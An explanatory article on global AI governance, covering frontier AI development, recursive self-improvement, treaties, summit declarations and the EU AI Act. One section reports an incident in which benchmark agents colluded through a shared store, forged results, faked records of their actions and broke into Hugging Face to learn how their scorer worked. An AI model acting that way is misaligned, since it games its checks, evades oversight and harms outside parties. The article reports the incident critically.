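# Global AI governance: treaties, regulation, alliances, and how far a safety-focused lab can influence them

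## Who builds frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

Global AI governance is the effort by states to set common rules for artificial intelligence, especially the most capable systems. It includes treaties, national laws that reach foreign companies, restrictions on the sale of computer chips, and declarations that governments sign at summits. Nearly all of the most capable systems come from a handful of companies in the United States and China. The companies compete with one another, and so do the two governments.

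### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A program that only plays chess doesn't qualify, however well it plays. Frontier models include systems such as Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT series, which write software, answer questions about medicine or law and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The frontier moves quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the Claude model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and its successor two years later could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

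Training such a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", using an enormous quantity of data until the model's output improves. The main input is compute, the computing power that trains or runs a model. Engineers measure training compute in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the largest training runs have passed 10^26. A leading AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need about 3,000 years to do that many. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about a month, allowing for the fact that real clusters run well below their rated speed. At $30,000 each, a price within the usual range, those chips cost $3 billion, not including the building, cooling or electricity.

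Those chips depend on a small number of companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and Google designs its own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Much of the memory comes from South Korea. China's Huawei also designs chips, but US-led restrictions bar Chinese buyers from the most advanced AI chips, as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

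Building frontier AI takes skilled people as well as chips. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Few organisations do both at the frontier. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models, whose makers keep the weights private and sell access online. The leaders at the end of 2026 are Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco, and Google, whose AI laboratory DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Meta and Amazon also train large models. In China the main developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

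### How far China and open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models to gain wide adoption abroad. The lag between open and closed models is therefore a fair but inexact proxy for the lag between China and the United States.

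Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by taking each open model's score on a composite index of tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then, Anthropic's newest model scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models. China therefore leads the United States by about three months among models that anyone can download.

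Other measures give different results. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Kimi ranked second in October on another index by the same testers, behind a Claude model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

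That last difference matters because developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. Raschka also points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Three months is best read as a low estimate, and the true gap may be as long as most of a year. The gap has not closed steadily either. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

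### AI that helps to build AI

A lag of a few months matters more if frontier progress is accelerating, and there is evidence that it is. The suspected cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for the endpoint of this process, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says nobody has reached that point yet.

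By the labs' own figures, AI already does a large share of their research and development. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. In September the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents' success varies by task. In OpenAI's November figures, which Udinmwen relayed in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that serves finished models.

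Most of these numbers measure activity rather than progress. Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain, and OpenAI observes that whatever agents do worst will become the bottleneck. A more useful estimate comes from outside the labs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. When it included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

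Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers speed up.

### Three dangers, and why one country cannot contain them

Governments worry about many effects of AI, from lost jobs to faked videos, but rules for frontier AI mainly target three dangers: misuse, loss of control, and an advantage so large that it destabilises relations between states.

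Misuse means that someone with bad intentions uses a model for skills that once required a team of specialists. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons. There is already hard evidence that models can help with cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory work, which a model cannot supply, but it can help with planning and with finding out why an experiment failed.

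Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them, and that people cannot correct or stop them. Recursive self-improvement makes this harder to rule out, because each generation of models does more of the work of building the next and people have less time to inspect the result. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

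The danger between states is that one pulls so far ahead in AI that it gains a decisive military or economic edge, or that a rival takes reckless steps to prevent this. ABC News reported that President Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins". A government that believes this has a reason to take fewer precautions against the other two dangers.

The United States can do a good deal alone because it has legal authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build most frontier AI. But the risks would still cross borders. A model on a server in Virginia can answer users in Lagos and Lyon, and an attacker can use it against a hospital in a third country whose government had no say in the model's safeguards. Providers can block some users, and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, but most of the world can still connect.

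Model weights are even harder to contain because they are files. Once a company has published them or a thief has stolen them, no government can recall them. Anyone can copy them across any border, train out the safeguards at modest cost, and run the resulting model where no regulator is looking.

A halt in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to carry on. If the United States had halted all training of new models in December 2026, Moonshot would, on Raschka's figures, have needed about three months to match what American companies were then selling. It might have taken longer if, as Washington alleges, Chinese companies extract capabilities from American systems, because there would have been no new American models to extract from. Even so, a country that halted alone would probably keep its lead for months, or at best a year or two, after which the most capable systems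 would belong to developers beyond the reach of its laws.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test at OpenAI gave people a concrete case of loss of control to study. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

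OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known weakness to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. An oversight in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, the agents with those tasks noticed that they all fetched software packages from one shared store, where they could leave each other messages by creating directories. On the evening of July 8 one of them started what became a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents found it and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

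Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. But they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flags honestly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the forged flags would have passed. The agents still spent days trying to defeat it. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own run but give the group information. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agent's actions, and all of these fakes were small trials.

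The attack grew out of this work. Hugging Face is a platform where developers around the world share models and datasets, and the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server disclose unrelated data by uploading a malicious dataset. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own code on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help their "peers". The attack subsided on July 12, when many of the runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

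The Decoder initially reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. That is more disturbing than stealing answers, which is ordinary cheating, because the agents were trying to corrupt the means of catching them. However, the agents always targeted the automated scorer, and METR saw no case in which one tampered with its records to deceive people.

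OpenAI set the inquiry's scope and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The victim has, however, confirmed the break-in. The main model involved was an internal one, so a law that applies only when a company releases a product would not have covered the incident.

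OpenAI discovered on July 20 that agents had compromised its own research systems too, and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. By September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). That month Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which cites recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling them. He now warns that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. METR's inquiry neither supports nor refutes that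 forecast. But the incident is hard to dismiss as one company's mistake, since METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major developers.

The heads of the leading labs were now asking for limits that they had recently resisted or thought premature. Governments changed their positions less. Trump still argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Amodei's essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and Beijing responded to the essay by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

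The companies want a restraint that none of them can impose on the others, and the two governments that could impose it distrust each other's motives. This leaves open what could bind rivals when each stands to gain by continuing while the other stops, and what one company can add if it builds the technology while believing it is dangerous.

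## International treaties, declarations and codes now in place

Between 2019 and 2026, governments agreed on one AI treaty, several sets of principles, a code of conduct for companies and a series of summit declarations. All except the treaty are soft law, meaning they state expectations without creating legal duties. Whether a text is binding does not determine how precise it is, because states can write a treaty too vague for anyone to break or a declaration specific enough to check line by line.

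### What makes a commitment binding

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, offer a finer measure. They break down the legal character of a rule into three properties:

- **Obligation:** the rule binds in law, so a state's conduct comes under the ordinary scrutiny of international law.
- **Precision:** the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids.
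- **Delegation:** the parties have given a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are each a matter of degree, and a rule can score high on one and low on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of principles for relations between the Cold War blocs in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. In ranking instruments, Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least. They count a regular meeting where the parties consult and bargain as low delegation.

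The measure leaves out how demanding a rule is and whether states obey it, so that researchers can use it to test whether more law produces more compliance. It also leaves out who has signed. That is a serious gap for frontier AI, because even a precise and enforceable treaty would achieve little if it didn't cover the few companies that do most of the frontier work. The instruments below therefore face a fourth test, whether they cover the states and firms that build frontier AI.

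### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated the first binding treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. It requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, protect democratic processes, and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights. Parties must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, including, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but need not impose one.

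Similar qualifiers appear throughout the text. For instance, a party takes measures on reliability "as appropriate", and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. A government that did very little could plausibly claim to comply. The convention sets no compute or capability threshold for stricter duties and has no separate rules for frontier models.

The convention is even looser on private companies. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party need only "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has chosen to apply the chapters, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.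 The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act. The United States made no declaration when it signed, so its choice remains open until it ratifies.

The convention wholly or partly exempts three kinds of activity. National defence is entirely exempt. Parties need not apply the convention to work that protects their national security, although that work must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased system of this kind. A lawyer could argue that a test able to break into another company meets the exception, but the wording is unclear on this point. Even where research is exempt, parties must exchange "relevant and useful information" about the risks that arise in it, again "as appropriate".

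No court enforces these commitments. Each party reports on its own measures to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference is made up of representatives of the same governments and can recommend how to interpret the text. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party must also set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, which would probably matter more to a company than any institution in Strasbourg. A party can leave at about three months' notice.

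The convention is not yet in force according to the official record, although some accounts say it is. The only ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to May 15, 2026. There were 21 signatories when Albania joined them in June. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed in its own name, but an August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) reported that all three had ratified the convention and that it would take effect on November 1, 2025.

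Two years after it opened for signature in Vilnius, the convention, the only treaty on AI, is not in force and binds no one. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. To be in force by early December 2026, it needed the fifth by the end of August, but in late October the Dutch record still listed only one.

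If the AI convention takes effect, it will rank high on obligation and low on precision and delegation. Abbott and colleagues put the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in the same class. The comparison is encouraging because states followed the ozone convention within two years with the Montreal Protocol, which had precise and elaborate rules. The AI convention also allows for later instruments on specific issues, but an amendment to the convention itself takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

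The treaty is weaker in the countries it covers. The United States signed it the day it opened for signature, in the last months of the Biden administration, but has not ratified it. China did not help draft it and could join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

### Principles and codes for companies

The oldest non-binding instrument is the set of AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and revised in 2024. Under the principles, AI should respect human rights, be transparent and robust, and have someone accountable for it. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely switch off a system that threatens undue harm. Nearly fifty governments, including the United States, adhere to the principles. China does not, but in 2019 it endorsed a G20 version drawn from them. The principles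 are too general for anyone to say that a particular model breaks them.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is more specific. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also names the risk that models copy themselves or train other models. Since 2025 companies have been able to answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have taken part. Outsiders can compare what companies claim to do, but nobody audits the answers. No Chinese developer reports under the scheme.

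In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which come closer than any other non-binding instrument to limiting frontier development. Each company promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. According to the UK government's announcement, in extreme cases the companies would "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also promised accountable internal governance and public transparency about their approach.

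Under the promise to stop, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, and no outside body can overrule it. Coverage of American companies is good, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon all signed. From China, Zhipu joined at the start, and more companies had followed by February 2025, when the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on that list, so the commitments don't cover the company with the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026.

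An earlier voluntary pledge gives some idea of how well such promises hold. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report relayed in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Less than six months had passed, and the delay didn't amount to a refusal. But the institute couldn't compel the developers to comply, and the promise of "access" was vague enough to dispute.

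### The summits, and who refused to sign

The Bletchley summit in Britain produced the first declaration on frontier AI that both the United States and China signed. Twenty-eight countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to keep talking.

Ministers at the Seoul summit went further on substance. They recognised that a future model might evade human oversight by deception or by copying itself, and agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that China took part in person, but China did not sign the ministers' statement.

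The statement from the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, instead deals with access to AI, energy, jobs and development (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It commends the work at Bletchley and Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but contains no risk thresholds. About sixty countries and regional bodies signed, including China and the EU, but the United States and Britain refused.

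Britain and the United States had very different reasons for refusing to sign, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. A British spokesperson complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to attack the EU's "excessive regulation", as reported in Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). Signing would have placed no legal obligations on the United States, so its refusal suggests that governments don't regard these texts as empty.

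The New Delhi Declaration followed a year later. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations as signatories, including the United States and China, and later counts reached 91. All the G7 members endorsed it, including Britain, which had not signed the previous year's declaration. But according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration had no concrete commitments. It pointed instead to voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capabilities. The lack of commitments probably helps explain why so many signed.

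### Shared evidence and a permanent forum

Several institutions work on the assumption that governments may still agree about facts when they disagree about rules. The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report recommends no policies and contains no commitments, so the four tests don't apply to it.

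The United Nations has set up something similar with a wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against.

The panel published a preliminary report on July 1. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said there is currently no scientific guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel said that governments need evidence in order to act, but that the evidence may become clear only when it is too late. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies need both scientific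 independence and the trust of governments, and that they decline if they lose the balance between the two. The American vote has already damaged that trust in the United States, where it matters most.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The delegations did not agree on the basis for discussion. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared their statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded AI governance in human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The delegations also said little about where states could deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. The common theme was access to the technology, which most countries lack.

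Those countries reasonably want access, but an agreement about it would do little to restrain a frontier developer. The Dialogue also has no power to impose restraint. It produces a summary by its co-chairs, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. The second meeting, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, has a slightly harder task. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those understandings will feed into a review of the UN's wider agreement on digital policy in September 2027.

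A smaller group does technical work. Britain and the United States founded government institutes to test frontier models in 2023, and other governments followed. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the EU formed a network to develop common testing methods, which China is not part of. Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' staff can examine models in more depth than diplomats can, but the network has no authority to require access to a model or block its release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that experts who reviewed the summer's meetings generally wanted independent evaluators in addition to these institutes. The experts also saw China working towards an institutional structure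 of its own.

Against the four tests, the instruments look like this:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Frontier states and firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | High, but not in force | Low | Low | US signed, not ratified; China outside |
| OECD principles | None | Low | Low | US in; China only through the G20 version |
| G7 Hiroshima code | None | Moderate | Low | Main US developers report; no Chinese ones |
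| Seoul commitments | None | Moderate; firms set their own thresholds | None | Main US developers; not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba |
| Summit declarations | None | Low | None | US and China signed at Bletchley and New Delhi; US refused in Paris |
| UN panel and Dialogue | None | Low | Low | Open to all states; US opposed the panel's appointment |
| Network of AI institutes | None | Low | Low | US in; China outside |

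The delegation column is the least surprising, because states guard the right to interpret their own obligations in many fields. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise but delegated little. *Can Legalization Last?* finds the same combination in the international rules on whaling, where it survived years of pressure in the United States for stronger outside authority. AI is unusual in that obligation and precision are missing too.

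### Whether soft law leads to hard law

Defenders of the soft instruments see them as a step toward binding ones. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states often have good reasons to prefer soft arrangements, which are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty and handle uncertainty better. States can agree on a common vocabulary first and add duties later.

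Human rights law developed in this way. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was aspirational and not very precise. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned much of it into binding obligations, defined concepts that the declaration had only sketched, and created modest institutions to implement them.

The definition of an AI system in the Council of Europe's treaty is almost word for word the one the OECD settled on in 2023, a small example of non-binding wording entering a treaty. Bengio similarly saw the Seoul commitments as an important step towards an international regime, though he commented in Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

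The American government also seems to believe that soft law becomes binding over time, and objects to it for that reason. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that mostly arranged a three-day meeting for states to exchange views, though it had supported a similar resolution the year before. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation called the resolution a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The vote also weakened one of the few places where states might discuss military AI, since the Council of Europe convention excludes defence.

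Critics fear that soft law takes the place of hard law, because a declaration gives ministers something to announce and reduces the pressure for a treaty. The standard example is the attempt to agree a forest convention. Many rich countries wanted one before the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, but Malaysia, India and other developing countries with large forests saw it as a limit on the use of their own resources. Governments at the summit settled for the Forest Principles, whose full title includes the words "non-legally binding". The UN adopted another non-binding forest instrument in 2007, and there is still no global forest treaty.

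At the Seoul AI summit, Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The government's answer began, "The agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves."

On present evidence, international rulemaking on AI looks more like that on forests than that on human rights. With both AI and forests, the countries that hold the resource would bear most of the burden of a binding rule. The United States, which has most of the frontier AI, has been the most prominent objector. But all its refusals date from after January 2025, so a later administration might reverse them, as the current one reversed the US vote on military AI.

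Declarations and vague framework treaties can lead to stronger rules, but this sometimes takes decades. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights came 18 years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and took another ten to enter into force. The ozone treaties moved from a vague framework to exact rules in two years. The AI convention has received one ratification in about the same time.

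## National and regional laws that reach foreign developers

A government doesn't need a treaty to regulate a foreign company that wants to sell in its territory. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Act applies wherever the company has its headquarters, and that it covers OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU didn't need the US or China to agree, so this kind of law can bind frontier developers that no treaty covers, but only to the extent that they need access to the market.

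### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way European rules spread beyond Europe. A company that sells worldwide has to meet the rules of its strictest large market. If making two versions of a product costs more than following the strict rule everywhere, the company follows it everywhere, including in countries that never passed it. For example, the EU required new phones to have a USB-C socket from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones over worldwide in 2023 rather than make a separate model for Europe. Foreign governments sometimes copy the law as well, often because firms that already comply want their local rivals to bear the same cost.

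Bradford sets five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to shape how firms operate worldwide. The market must be too large for firms to abandon, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also target something that can't move elsewhere to avoid them, which is mostly true of consumers but not of capital. Finally, it must be impossible or too expensive for firms to follow the strict rules only in that market.

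The EU has some 450 million mostly well-off consumers, and AI companies have shown that they want these customers. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI took the service offline there and restored it about four weeks later with fuller privacy notices and an age check. A lab short of chips could sell the same capacity elsewhere, so it may lose less by leaving Europe than the size of the market suggests. The EU's rules are stricter than the American state laws described below. A lab that trains its models in Texas must still follow the EU's rules when it sells in Europe.

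Enforcement is more doubtful. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has 145 staff. Of these, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Political will may matter as much as staffing. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price".

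Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. No lab would pay for a second training run to make a European model, so once it has tested its model or secured the weights to comply with EU law, customers everywhere benefit. Access can still vary by country, because a provider can see roughly where a user is and switch features off at almost no cost. Apple, for example, made one phone for the whole world, but it lets iPhone owners install apps from rival stores in the EU, where the law requires it, and not in the United States.

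A developer can also withhold its product from a jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta kept the Llama models that handle both images and text out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. European rules had no effect on how Meta built or tested them, and people who used them elsewhere were still exposed to any risks the models posed.

The mechanism is even harder to apply to open weights, because a licence can forbid use in Europe but can't keep the file out. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the model's provider, even though it didn't train the model and may be unable to evaluate it. If the developer hasn't excluded the EU, it owes the full duties once the model is powerful enough, because the Act's lighter treatment of open-source models no longer applies. But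 a European fine threatens a developer like Moonshot, which gives its best weights away, only if it has revenue or assets in Europe.

The Brussels effect should therefore be fairly strong for what a lab does to a model before selling it, but weak for whether, where and in what form the lab releases it.

### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The Act classifies models mainly by training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that today's frontier models far exceed, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk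 despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is unusually capable.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the developers who build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the Act adds four duties:

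- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model, and the machines that hold it, against theft and attack.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, adds detail to the EU AI Act's broad wording. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, gives the AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on the market, and normally brings in outside evaluators. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for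 a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer. A developer that refuses the Code, as Meta did, still has the same duties under the Act but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

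Like the Seoul commitments, the Code is weakened by letting each company define the level of risk it will not accept. However, the AI Office receives the company's reasoning, can demand the evidence, and can penalise the company if its choice falls short of the Act.

### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for a year nobody could enforce them. The Commission's powers began on August 2, 2026. A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but left the rules for general-purpose models alone. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and the Commission give these dates:

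| Rule | Enforceable from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
| Older general-purpose models | August 2, 2027 |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI; labelling deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale in August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| New ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content | December 2, 2026 |
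| High-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The extra year for older models hardly matters at the frontier, where models from before August 2025 are out of date.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or have others test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. In a serious case it can restrict a model in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German-language report, a provider also risks a fine for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model. Before the Commission orders anything, it normally holds a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

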